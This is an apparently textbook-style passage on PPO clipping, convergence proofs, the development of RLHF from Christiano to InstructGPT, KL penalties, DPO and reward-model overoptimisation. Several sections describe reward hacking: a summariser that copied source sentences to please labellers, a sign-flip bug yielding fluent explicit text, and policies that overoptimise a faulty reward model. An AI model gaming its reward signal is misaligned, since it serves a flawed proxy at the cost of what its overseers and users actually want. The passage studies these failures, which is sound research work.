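Standard PPO outscores plain TRPO by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. When TRPO is given the extra features too (TRPO+), PPO's lead shrinks to 242 on Walker2d and 47 on Hopper, and TRPO+ wins by 224 on Humanoid. The second comparison slightly favours TRPO+, because the team searched for its best set of features but used the standard set for PPO. Even so, much of PPO's apparent advantage on these tasks came from features that work with either algorithm.

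### Is clipping necessary?

Engstrom and colleagues conclude that PPO does not need clipping to perform well. Their results support this on Humanoid and, less clearly, on Hopper. But on Walker2d, the version without clipping scored 13% lower than standard PPO, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap.

Wang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They tested PPO without the clip and with the clip widened to ε = 0.6, and both versions failed on all their tasks, with large swings in performance. The clip did not keep ratios within its limits, but ratios and KL divergences were much larger without it.

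The learning rate may explain the disagreement. When Engstrom and colleagues tuned PPO without clipping, the best policy learning rates were between 0.00002 and 0.00007, roughly five to eight times lower than those for standard PPO on the same tasks. The 2017 comparison, in which the unclipped version failed, used 0.0003 for every objective, and Wang and colleagues list the same rate for their PPO variants. If this explanation is right, small steps can partly substitute for clipping, and clipping makes larger steps usable. None of these papers tested this by varying only the learning rate and the clip.

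### Proposed repairs

Wang and colleagues tried to make PPO confine the policy more strictly. One of their changes, which they call rollback, gives the objective a downward slope outside the clip range. For a positive advantage and a ratio above 1 + ε, the term becomes

[ −αρ_t + (1 + α)(1 + ε) ] A_t

With α = 0.3 and ε = 0.2, a token with an advantage of 1 contributes 1.2 at a ratio of 1.2, but only 1.11 at a ratio of 1.5. The slope above 1.2 is −0.3, so the token's own gradient now pushes the ratio back down. This lowered the share of ratios outside the clipping range.

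Their main proposal, Truly PPO, uses KL divergence instead of the ratio to trigger a penalty. It leaves the surrogate unchanged while the divergence at a state is below a limit. Above the limit, it subtracts α times the divergence if the ratio has moved in the direction favoured by the advantage. On Walker2d, Truly PPO reached a reward of 3,000 after 244,000 time steps, compared with 454,000 for PPO. Its average reward late in training was 25% higher than PPO's on Walker2d and 15% higher on Hopper. It did slightly worse than PPO on Swimmer, an easier task.

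Wang and colleagues also prove that one version of Truly PPO cannot lower performance, but they did not run that version. It penalises the largest divergence over all states and sets α to the coefficient in TRPO's bound, which is 39,600 A_max at γ = 0.99, whereas the experiments used α = 5. The gains are therefore experimental evidence for a tighter limit, and the proof does not cover the version that produced them.

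Hsu and colleagues argue for returning to a KL penalty because clipping can fail on problems absent from the usual benchmarks. In one of their examples, the policy chooses among 100 actions. Half give no reward, almost all the rest give about 0.5, and one gives 1. If a batch does not include the best action, the clipped objective raises the probabilities of the mediocre actions in that batch by up to a factor of 1 + ε. After several such batches, the best action is so unlikely that the policy may never sample it.

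Clipped PPO got stuck in about half of the runs. Cutting the learning rate by a factor of 100 reduced the failure rate to 15%, while PPO with a penalty on KL(π_θ ‖ π_old) succeeded in all 20 runs. With 1,000 actions, however, even PPO with the penalty found the best action in only about 30% of runs, compared with less than 10% for clipping. Atari games have at most 18 actions, so tests on them could not have revealed the problem.

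Another example has a continuous action and a narrow region of high reward. A normally distributed policy first finds the region and becomes very concentrated there. Its gradient for actions far from the mean is then so large that a single sample can move the policy out of the region, and clipping does nothing to bring it back within that batch. A KL penalty helped, as did replacing the normal distribution with a Beta distribution, which has a bounded range. With Beta policies, the KL penalty roughly matched or beat clipping on most of the standard robot tasks. Clipping's lead in the 2017 comparison may therefore have depended on the use of normal distributions.

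### Convergence proofs for clipped PPO

Convergence proofs for PPO appeared several years after the algorithm, and each applies to a modified version of it or assumes a condition that clipping alone does not ensure.

Huang, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality*, gave the first proof that a variant of clipped PPO reaches the best possible policy. They start from the fact that each clipped term can be rewritten as a constant minus a hinge loss, a standard loss for classifiers:

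L_t^CLIP = A_t + ε|A_t| − |A_t| max( 0, ε − sign(A_t)(ρ_t − 1) )

The sign of the advantage acts as the correct label, the change in the ratio as the classifier's output, and ε as the margin that output has to reach. For an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 1.5, the formula gives −1 + 0.2 − 0.7 = −1.5, as in the table of four cases. Each term is weighted by |A_t|, so getting the sign of an advantage wrong does little harm if the advantage is close to zero, which is where Huang and colleagues expect most such mistakes.

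Their simplest result is for a policy that stores a separate probability for every action in every state. It assumes exact advantages and infinitely many samples of every state and action. For neural networks, they split each update into two stages. The algorithm first multiplies the old probabilities by exponential factors to get improved ones, then trains the network to reproduce them. Standard PPO instead applies the gradient to the network's weights. The proof also needs very wide two-layer networks and a limit on how far the states visited by the best policy can differ from those in the data. Under these conditions, the gap between the best policy found in T updates and the optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The clip range ε affects only the constant factor in this rate, because it determines how many of the inner steps take effect, not their size.

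Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, stay closer to the way PPO reuses data. They treat it as policy-gradient ascent in which the first step on each batch is correct and the later ones are increasingly biased. They prove that this bias is at most proportional to the distance between the current weights and those of π_old. With exact gradients, N batches, K steps per batch and a small enough learning rate η, the smallest squared gradient that the algorithm reaches is at most

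2Δ / (ηNK) + η²B²(K − 1)(2K − 1) / 6

Here Δ is the initial gap to the best performance, and B combines constants for the bias and the size of the gradients. More steps per batch shrink the first term, which measures slow progress, and enlarge the second, which comes from outdated data. The factor (K − 1)(2K − 1)/6 is zero for one step, 28.5 for 10 steps and about 34,000 for 320. Reusing a batch therefore helps if the learning rate is small and harms otherwise. A small gradient means only that slight changes to the weights would bring little improvement, so the policy could still be far from the best one.

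Döring and colleagues' result for sampled data assumes that the advantage estimates have limited bias, and this bias leaves a permanent error term in the bound. The result also uses a simplified objective that clips without taking the minimum, so it drops the gradient of any token whose ratio is outside the range, whatever the sign of its advantage. This version failed in the tests by Wang and colleagues. The theorem doesn't conflict with those tests, because it requires small learning rates and its constants are huge, as Döring and colleagues acknowledge.

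The most recent proof, from October 2026, includes the critic. Su, Liu and colleagues, in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, keep the usual clip with its minimum and analyse a policy and a critic that learn together from reused batches. With suitable settings, the policy's average squared gradient and the critic's average squared error both shrink in proportion to T^(−2/5) over T updates. The result requires that the critic can represent the true values exactly and that every relevant action keeps at least some minimum probability. Unless a tighter limit on the probability ratios is available, one error term is proportional to the inverse square of that minimum. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the minimum is at most 0.00001, so its inverse square is at least 10 billion.

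Su and colleagues also assume that the average KL divergence from π_old stays below a limit κ at every step on a batch. The earlier counterexamples show that clipping cannot guarantee this. Many implementations monitor the divergence and stop reusing a batch when it gets too high, but they estimate it from sampled data, so this check does not by itself establish that the true average stays below κ.

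Given the KL budget, clipping adds an error term to the bound that is proportional to κ(1 + 1/ε)². The factor (1 + 1/ε)² is 36 at ε = 0.2 and 121 at ε = 0.1. If κ stays the same, a narrower clip range weakens the guarantee because clipping discards more of the gradient. Su and colleagues caution that this is an upper bound and may not match the actual error.

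## 2017 to 2022: assembling RLHF from its parts

Researchers tested PPO on robots and games with programmed reward functions. Many tasks have no such function because people can recognise a good result but can't write a formula for it. Between 2017 and 2022, four OpenAI papers, the first produced with DeepMind, addressed this problem by combining the Bradley-Terry model with policy-gradient training and then adding a KL penalty.

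### 2017: comparisons of video clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players that never saw the task's true reward. A person watched two clips of behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, called a tie, or answered "can't tell". The reward model gave a reward to every moment of a clip, and the clip's score was the sum:

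P(clip 1 preferred) = σ( Σ_t r_φ(clip 1, t) − Σ_t r_φ(clip 2, t) )

A tie counted as half a win for each clip. The team asked for comparisons rather than scores because people compared clips more consistently than they scored them. They trained the policy with TRPO on the robot tasks and A2C on Atari, while continuing to train the reward model on new comparisons.

On eight robot tasks, an agent trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched one trained on the true reward. Human answers were usually only slightly less useful than computer-generated ones that always followed the true reward. The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent did better than one trained on the game's own score, but in Qbert it never got past the first level. Each of these results from human comparisons comes from a single run. The team also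 taught Hopper, a one-legged robot, to do backflips, for which no reward function existed. That took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

Collecting all the comparisons at the start worked badly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had learned only from the behaviour of an untrained policy, and its scores were unreliable for the policy's later behaviour. The same problem occurs in language models.

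### The reward-model loss

Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome by passing a weighted sum of inputs through the logistic function σ. Let z be 1 if a person prefers the first of two answers and 0 if they prefer the second. The Bradley-Terry model gives the first outcome the probability P = σ(r_φ(x,y_1) − r_φ(x,y_2)), so the negative log-likelihood of the label is

−z log P − (1 − z) log(1 − P)

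Since 1 − σ(u) = σ(−u), the two cases have the same form. Writing y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one, the loss is

loss(φ) = −log σ( r_φ(x,y_w) − r_φ(x,y_l) )

The last layer of a reward model computes a weighted sum of features, vᵀf(x,y), so the score difference between the preferred answer y_w and the rejected answer y_l is vᵀ( f(x,y_w) − f(x,y_l) ). If the features are fixed, the Bradley-Terry model is logistic regression on feature differences, with no intercept because swapping the two answers must turn the preference probability P into 1 − P. A neural reward model learns the features f as well as the weights v.

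The derivative of log σ(u) is 1 − σ(u), which gives

∇loss = −(1 − P_w) [ ∇r_φ(x,y_w) − ∇r_φ(x,y_l) ], where P_w = σ( r_φ(x,y_w) − r_φ(x,y_l) )

The factor 1 − P_w is the probability that the model assigns to the answer the labeller rejected. Each step raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's, and the step is larger when this probability is higher. The table shows this for the tomato replies, whose current scores are 3, 2, 1 and −2.

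| Preferred | Rejected | Score gap | Weight, 1 − P_w | Weight with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, botanically | No, never | 5 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| No, legally | Yes, obviously | 1 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Yes, obviously | Yes, botanically | −2 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| No, never | Yes, botanically | −5 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

The last column uses an adjustment from the 2017 paper. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because raters still make some mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. For a score gap u, the predicted probability becomes 0.9σ(u) + 0.05, which always lies between 5% and 95%. The label in the last row has the greatest weight in the table under the plain formula, but little weight with the adjustment, because it is probably a slip. However, a correct label that exposes a serious error in the reward model also loses weight.

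The three language-model papers use the plain Bradley-Terry formula. If labellers choose the worse answer 5% of the time, however bad it is, the formula fits best with a reward gap of ln 19 ≈ 2.9, so all large differences in quality get about the same gap.

### 2019: PPO on a language model

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, moved the method to text and used PPO to train a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Labellers saw four continuations of a passage and picked the best one, which spread the effort of reading the passage over more answers. The loss is the negative logarithm of Luce's choice probability, with b as the chosen answer:

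loss(φ) = −log( e^{r_φ(x,y_b)} / Σ_i e^{r_φ(x,y_i)} )

The reward model now scored a whole text at once rather than each moment separately.

The new ingredient was a penalty for moving away from the original model, an idea that the team took from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues:

R(x,y) = r_φ(x,y) − β log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The second term, averaged over the policy's own responses, is β times the KL divergence of π_θ from π_ref. Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for this penalty. It discourages the policy from putting all its probability on a few responses, and it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable. On their style tasks it was also part of the goal, because labellers judged only style, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent. Without the penalty, a model rewarded for positive sentiment wrote strings such as "sound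 flowed instantly easily easily easily".

A coding error also showed the separate effects of the reward and the KL penalty. It flipped the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish, but it also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model's output stayed close to natural language. The researchers had instructed labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

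Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from π_ref, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments the team therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted β after each batch:

e = clip( (KL − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β ← β(1 + 0.1e)

The target divergences were 10 nats (units of natural logarithm) for positive continuations and 6 for vividly descriptive ones. If the measured divergence is 9 when the target is 6, the relative error is 0.5, which the clip reduces to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. No batch can change β by more than that, so doubling it takes at least 35 batches. The PPO paper's adaptive penalty could double its coefficient after one batch, but it used the divergence from π_old.

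Five thousand human choices were enough for the style tasks. Labellers preferred the trained model to the original in 88% of comparisons for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness, and 20,000 choices gave no clear improvement. Summarisation was harder. With 60,000 choices, labellers preferred the model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles, but the model had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source in 71% of cases for Reddit and 98% for news. Using the first three sentences of the source as the summary did slightly better than the model.

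Copied sentences are usually accurate, and a labeller who checks mainly for copying can work fast. On Reddit summaries, a labeller and a researcher picked the same option out of four 38% of the time, compared with 61% for two researchers and 25% for random guessing. The reward model had fitted what the labellers did rather than what the researchers wanted, so a better optimiser would not have helped.

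### A reward for every token

PPO works token by token, so the penalised reward has to be divided among the tokens. The penalty splits by itself, because log-probabilities add up over tokens:

R_t = −β log( π_θ(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t) ) for t < T

R_T = r_φ(x,y) − β log( π_θ(a_T | s_T) / π_ref(a_T | s_T) )

With γ = 1, these rewards sum to R(x,y). Implementations compute them when they sample the response, while π_θ and π_old are still the same model, and keep them fixed for as long as the batch is in use.

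Suppose the policy generates "Yes" with probability 0.6, then "botanically" or "obviously" with probability 0.5 each. The reference policy generates "Yes" with probability 0.5, then "botanically" with probability 0.8 or "obviously" with probability 0.2. With β = 0.5, far higher than usual, the rewards are as follows.

| Reply | Score | R_1 | R_2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, botanically | 3 | −0.09 | 3.24 | 3.14 |
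| Yes, obviously | 1 | −0.09 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

The penalty increases the reward for "Botanically" because the policy gives it a lower probability than π_ref does. This can happen for individual tokens, but the penalty never increases the reward on average over tokens sampled from the policy.

The penalty also changes the state value that the critic estimates, which is now the expected score minus the penalties still to come. At the start of training, π_θ equals π_ref, so all the penalties are zero and the value is just the expected score.

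### 2020: summaries that people preferred to the originals

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried to improve label quality. Ziegler and colleagues had gathered labels continuously during training, which made it hard to catch careless work in time. The 2020 team sent out comparisons in large batches, trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. On a sample of pairs, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%).

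The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated the human summaries. Part of the gain came from length, since the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries within the 48-token limit. Adjusting for length lowered the preference for these models by about five percentage points, but people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter version's summaries about 65% of the time.

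The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When labellers had improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time. Doubling the amount of data added about 1.1 percentage points to the reward model's accuracy, and doubling the model's size added about 1.8.

Stiennon and colleagues also gave the critic its own network. The PPO paper had allowed the critic and policy to share one, but with a pretrained language model, the critic's early updates could partly destroy what the policy already knew. The separate critic was the same size as the policy and started as a copy of the reward model. This was a sensible starting point because the critic has to predict the reward model's scores, though it must learn to do so from unfinished text.

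### 2022: InstructGPT and its rankings

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to whatever customers typed into OpenAI's models. The reward model learned from the labellers' rankings, and the loss for a ranking of K answers is the average over its K(K − 1)/2 pairs:

loss(φ) = −( 2 / (K(K − 1)) ) Σ_pairs log σ( r_φ(x,y_w) − r_φ(x,y_l) )

At first the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer belongs to eight pairs. Shuffling spreads these pairs across different batches, so one pass can update the network on the same answer eight times. The team then put all 36 pairs from a ranking into the same batch, which gives one combined update. This stopped the overfitting and greatly improved accuracy on new comparisons.

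It also takes much less computation, because the network scores each of the nine answers once and reuses the scores, whereas processing the 36 pairs separately would take 72 evaluations. Dividing by the number of pairs gives each prompt the same weight in the loss. Without this, a ranking of nine answers would count six times as much as a ranking of four, which has only six pairs.

With all the pairs together, the push on an answer's score is again its actual wins minus its expected wins, divided by the number of pairs. If all nine scores start out equal, the top answer has eight wins against an expected four, so its push is (8 − 4)/36 ≈ 0.11. The middle answer has four wins, as expected, and gets no push.

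The trained reward model correctly predicted the choices of labellers in its training group 72.4% of the time, and those of labellers outside that group 69.6% of the time. It predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would have.

### Why the rewards need a zero and a scale

The loss depends only on score differences, so the average score after training is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero, and Stiennon and colleagues did the same with the human-written summaries.

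Adding the same constant to every reward does not, in theory, change which response is best, but it matters when another rule uses the same scale. Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation without a full stop in the right place. Their reward model's scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the original model's text, so −1 was one standard deviation below average. If the scores had averaged −5, the same rule would have rewarded continuations without the full stop.

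Under the Bradley-Terry model, the rewards for each prompt include a separate arbitrary constant, so subtracting the same number from all rewards cannot remove every constant. PPO instead uses the critic's value at each prompt as a baseline.

The scale of the rewards matters more, because halving every score has the same effect on the trade-off as doubling β. Christiano and colleagues and Ziegler and colleagues fixed the standard deviation of the rewards, while the two later papers only shifted their mean. β values from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

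### The whole loop

Training starts with two copies of the fine-tuned model, one that learns (π_θ) and one that stays frozen (π_ref). The critic starts as a copy of the reward model. Each iteration has seven steps.

1. Draw a batch of prompts and have the current policy write a response to each, sampling from its own probabilities. Store the log-probability of every token. This version of the policy is π_old for the batch.
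2. Score each complete response with the frozen reward model.
3. Run π_ref over the same tokens and compute the rewards R_t, with the penalty at every token and the score added at the last.
4. Run the critic over the tokens, form the residuals δ_t, and work backwards through each response to get the advantages A_t by GAE.
5. Split the batch into minibatches and take a gradient step on the clipped objective for each, once or several times over.
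6. Refit the critic to the targets A_t + V(s_t), or to the observed returns. Implementations usually do this on the same minibatches.
7. Throw the batch away and return to step 1. The updated policy becomes the new π_old, while π_ref does not change.

Take the reply "Yes, botanically" from the penalty example, with R_1 = −0.09 and R_2 = 3.24, and suppose the critic's values are 0.8 at the prompt and 2 after "Yes". The residuals are −0.09 + 2 − 0.8 = 1.11 and 3.24 − 2 = 1.24. With λ = 0.95, the second token's advantage is 1.24 and the first's is 1.11 + 0.95 × 1.24 ≈ 2.28. Both are positive, so the update raises both tokens' probabilities. At ε = 0.2, the incentive to raise them further ends when the probability of "Yes" reaches 0.72 and that of "botanically" reaches 0.6. The critic's new targets are 3.08 and 3.24.

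The three language-model papers used the following settings, all with γ = 1.

| Setting | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy parameters | 774 million | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion |
| β | Adaptive for style; 0.03 or 0.1 for summaries | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Responses per batch | 1,024 or 512 | 512 or 256 | 512 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 4 | 1 |
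| Responses in total | 2 million | 1 million | 256,000 |

Stiennon and colleagues set λ to 0.95. Ouyang and colleagues give a clip range of 0.2 but no value for λ. Their run took 4,000 gradient steps, eight for each of 500 batches, and used each of the 31,000 prompts about eight times. With so few steps per batch, clipping matters less here than in the 2017 robot experiments, which took 320 per batch.

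InstructGPT's reward model and critic had 6 billion parameters each, whatever the size of the policy. The team found that larger reward models were less stable in training, which made them worse starting points for the critic. Using larger models would also have greatly increased the compute needed for PPO.

The InstructGPT team also added a term to the PPO objective, because PPO alone made the model worse at some public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The term was the ordinary next-token objective on the original pretraining text, with its gradient multiplied by 27.8. (The paper calls this coefficient γ, but it is not a discount factor.) This reversed most of the benchmark losses and hardly changed the labellers' preference for the model's outputs.

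### What the clip and the KL penalty each limit

Both devices keep the policy close to an earlier version of itself, but the earlier versions differ.

| | Clip | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Measured from | π_old, which wrote the batch | π_ref, the frozen starting model |
| Resets | With every batch | Never |
| Acts on | The gradient of a token whose ratio has gone too far | The reward of every token |
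| Limits | Movement within one batch | Drift over the whole run |
| Setting | ε | β |

The clip cannot replace the KL penalty, because the changes it permits compound from batch to batch. If every batch raises a rare token's probability by a factor of 1.2, the upper limit of the clip range, the token is 237 times as likely after 30 batches, and InstructGPT's training had 500.

The penalty cannot replace the clip either, because its values are fixed when the responses are sampled. If the eighth gradient step on a batch moves the policy far from π_ref, the rewards in that batch do not change. The drift lowers the reward only from the next batch onwards, when the policy may already be writing bad text. The PPO paper also tested a KL penalty as an alternative to clipping, but that penalty was part of the objective and grew with every gradient step.

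At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the token that became 237 times as likely has a log-ratio of 5.5, which reduces the reward by 0.11 points. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 0.11 means that people prefer the better answer 53% of the time, so a slight improvement in the predicted preference would offset the penalty for a large change in a single token. The penalty becomes substantial when the log-ratios of many tokens add up. A response with a total log-ratio of 50 loses a full point, which corresponds to a 73% preference.

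Stiennon and colleagues trained three policies from the same starting model and with the same reward model, but with different values of β. The divergence from π_ref was 3.8 nats at β = 0.10, 9.4 at 0.07 and 19.0 at 0.05, so halving β made the divergence five times as large. They also asked people to judge summaries from policies that had drifted by different amounts. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but with further drift from π_ref, people liked the summaries less while the reward model predicted that they would like them more. For the policies that had drifted furthest, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

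## From 2019: the policy that the KL-penalised objective aims at

The KL penalty that Ziegler and colleagues added in 2019 gives the RLHF objective an exact solution. A short calculation gives the formula for this solution, which PPO can only approach by gradient steps. The formula allows learning from comparisons without reinforcement learning, and helps show when the penalty fails to protect against a faulty reward model.

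### The exact optimum

For one prompt x, the objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from π_ref:

J_β(π) = Σ_y π(y | x) [ r(x,y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

Since r = β log e^{r/β}, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J_β(π) = −β Σ_y π(y | x) log( π(y | x) / ( π_ref(y | x) e^{r(x,y)/β} ) )

This would be a KL divergence if the terms π_ref(y | x) e^{r(x,y)/β} summed to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z(x), turns them into a distribution:

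π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) e^{r(x,y)/β} / Z(x)

The objective is then

J_β(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π = π*. The best policy is therefore π*, the reference policy reweighted by e^{r/β}. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues give this derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) and trace the formula to earlier work, including Peters and Schaal's 2007 paper on robot control.

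In the paired-comparison example, answers A, B and C have scores of ln 4, 0 and −ln 4. If the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, their weights at β = 1 are 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.3 × ¼ = 0.075. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.375, gives the third row of the table.

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected score | KL from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_ref | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 | −0.14 | 0 |
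| Optimum at β = 2 | 0.381 | 0.476 | 0.143 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.582 | 0.364 | 0.055 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.860 | 0.134 | 0.005 | 1.19 | 1.06 |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.39 | 1.61 |

Always choosing A earns the highest score, but at β = 1 its penalised value is 1.39 − 1.61 = −0.22, which is worse than keeping the reference policy. The optimal policy reaches 0.73 − 0.41 = 0.32, or ln 1.375. No policy with the same or smaller divergence can have a higher expected score, because its J_β would then exceed this maximum.

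The odds between two answers show the effect of β most clearly:

π*(A) / π*(B) = π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) × e^{(r_A − r_B)/β}

At β = 1 the multiplier is 4, the Bradley-Terry odds that a person prefers A to B. At β = 0.5 it is 4² = 16. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02 it would be 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰. Two long responses can differ by that much in reference probability, so π_ref still matters at such a low β.

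Adding a constant c(x) to every reward for a prompt x multiplies all the weights and Z(x) by the same factor, e^{c(x)/β}, which cancels. The constant that the Bradley-Terry model leaves undetermined for each prompt therefore does not affect π*.

### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, e^{r/β} is the likelihood, and π* is the posterior. A likelihood cannot exceed 1, so the rewards must be zero or negative. Subtracting a constant from them achieves this.

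In the example, subtracting ln 4 leaves rewards of 0, −ln 4 and −ln 16. At β = 1 the likelihoods are 1, ¼ and 1/16. We could sample from π* by drawing answers from the reference policy and keeping every A, a quarter of the Bs and a sixteenth of the Cs. This would keep about 34% of the answers, and 58% of those would be A.

This would be far too wasteful for a real model, and Z(x) is a sum over too many responses to compute. RLHF instead searches for a policy π_θ that is close to π*. It does so by maximising J_β, which falls short of its maximum by exactly β KL(π_θ ‖ π*). Statisticians call this approach variational inference. Korbak and colleagues prove the equivalence for β = 1, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof for any β.

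The Bayesian view gives the penalty a purpose even when the reward model is perfect. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, and Korbak and colleagues argue that nobody wants a language model that can produce only one answer, however good. They also question whether reinforcement learning is the right framework, since other methods that minimise a divergence from a target distribution work well without it. Their account did not yet explain some facts, such as why the expected reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in RLHF experiments at Anthropic.

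### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues used the formula in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Any policy is therefore the optimum for some reward function, which one can read off from its log-ratios. The term with Z(x) is hard to compute, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. The term cancels:

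P(y_1 preferred to y_2) = σ( β log( π*(y_1 | x) / π_ref(y_1 | x) ) − β log( π*(y_2 | x) / π_ref(y_2 | x) ) )

The optimum at β = 0.5 confirms this. The log-ratio of A is ln(0.860/0.2) = 1.46 and that of B is ln(0.134/0.5) = −1.31. Multiplying their difference by β gives 1.39, or ln 4, so the formula returns the original 80% preference for A.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts the policy being trained in place of π* and maximises the likelihood of the human choices:

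loss(θ) = −log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

This is the reward-model loss with β log(π_θ/π_ref) as the score. Its gradient is

∇loss = −β(1 − P_w) [ ∇log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l | x) ]

where P_w is the probability that the policy's implied rewards assign to the human choice. As in reward-model training, the factor 1 − P_w gives more weight to pairs that the implied rewards rank wrongly. Dropping it could make the model's text degenerate. Training needs no separate reward model, no critic and no new samples.

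DPO and the two-stage method lead to the same policy only under these conditions:

- The Bradley-Terry model describes the preferences.
- The reference policy gives every response a positive probability, and β is above zero.
- The policy can represent any distribution, and the reward model any reward function.
- Both methods have enough comparisons and reach their optima.

The last condition matters because a dataset covers few of the possible responses. Suppose people compare A with B but never see C. At β = 1, the DPO loss fixes only the ratio of A's probability to B's, at 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Probabilities of 0.582, 0.364 and 0.055 for A, B and C give this ratio, and so do 0.0615, 0.0385 and 0.9. The second policy is optimal for a reward model that puts C 3.7 points above B, and the data do not rule out that reward model. Both methods then depend on how a network generalises to C, and the policy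 and reward networks may do so differently.

In a sentiment task with a known reward, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. Both methods have the same objective, so this version of PPO was not reaching the optimum. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, so these results are limited evidence about larger models.

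### Overoptimising a faulty reward

The formula guarantees the best trade-off between divergence and the reward model's score, but that score can be wrong. To illustrate this, we can add a fourth answer, D, to the example. The reference policy writes D once in 1,000 times, and B's probability falls to 0.499. The reward model scores D at 5, although its true score is −3.

| Policy | Probability of D | Reward model's score | True score | KL |
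|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_ref | 0.1% | −0.13 | −0.14 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 2 | 1.1% | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 9.7% | 1.15 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 85.6% | 4.45 | −2.40 | 5.65 |

Weakening the penalty at first improves the true score, because the policy writes more As. Below some value of β, the policy mostly writes Ds instead. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a similar example, in which the proxy reward still correlates positively with true quality under the reference policy. An accuracy test on the reference policy's typical answers could therefore miss the problem.

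Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and fall in real models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The team held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

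They used two methods of optimisation. One was PPO without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and which has a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

PPO: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. The original paper calls them α and β, but they are unrelated to the KL coefficient. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. The PPO curve peaks at d = e^{a/b − 1} and returns to its starting level at e times that distance, where the divergence is about 7.4 times as large.

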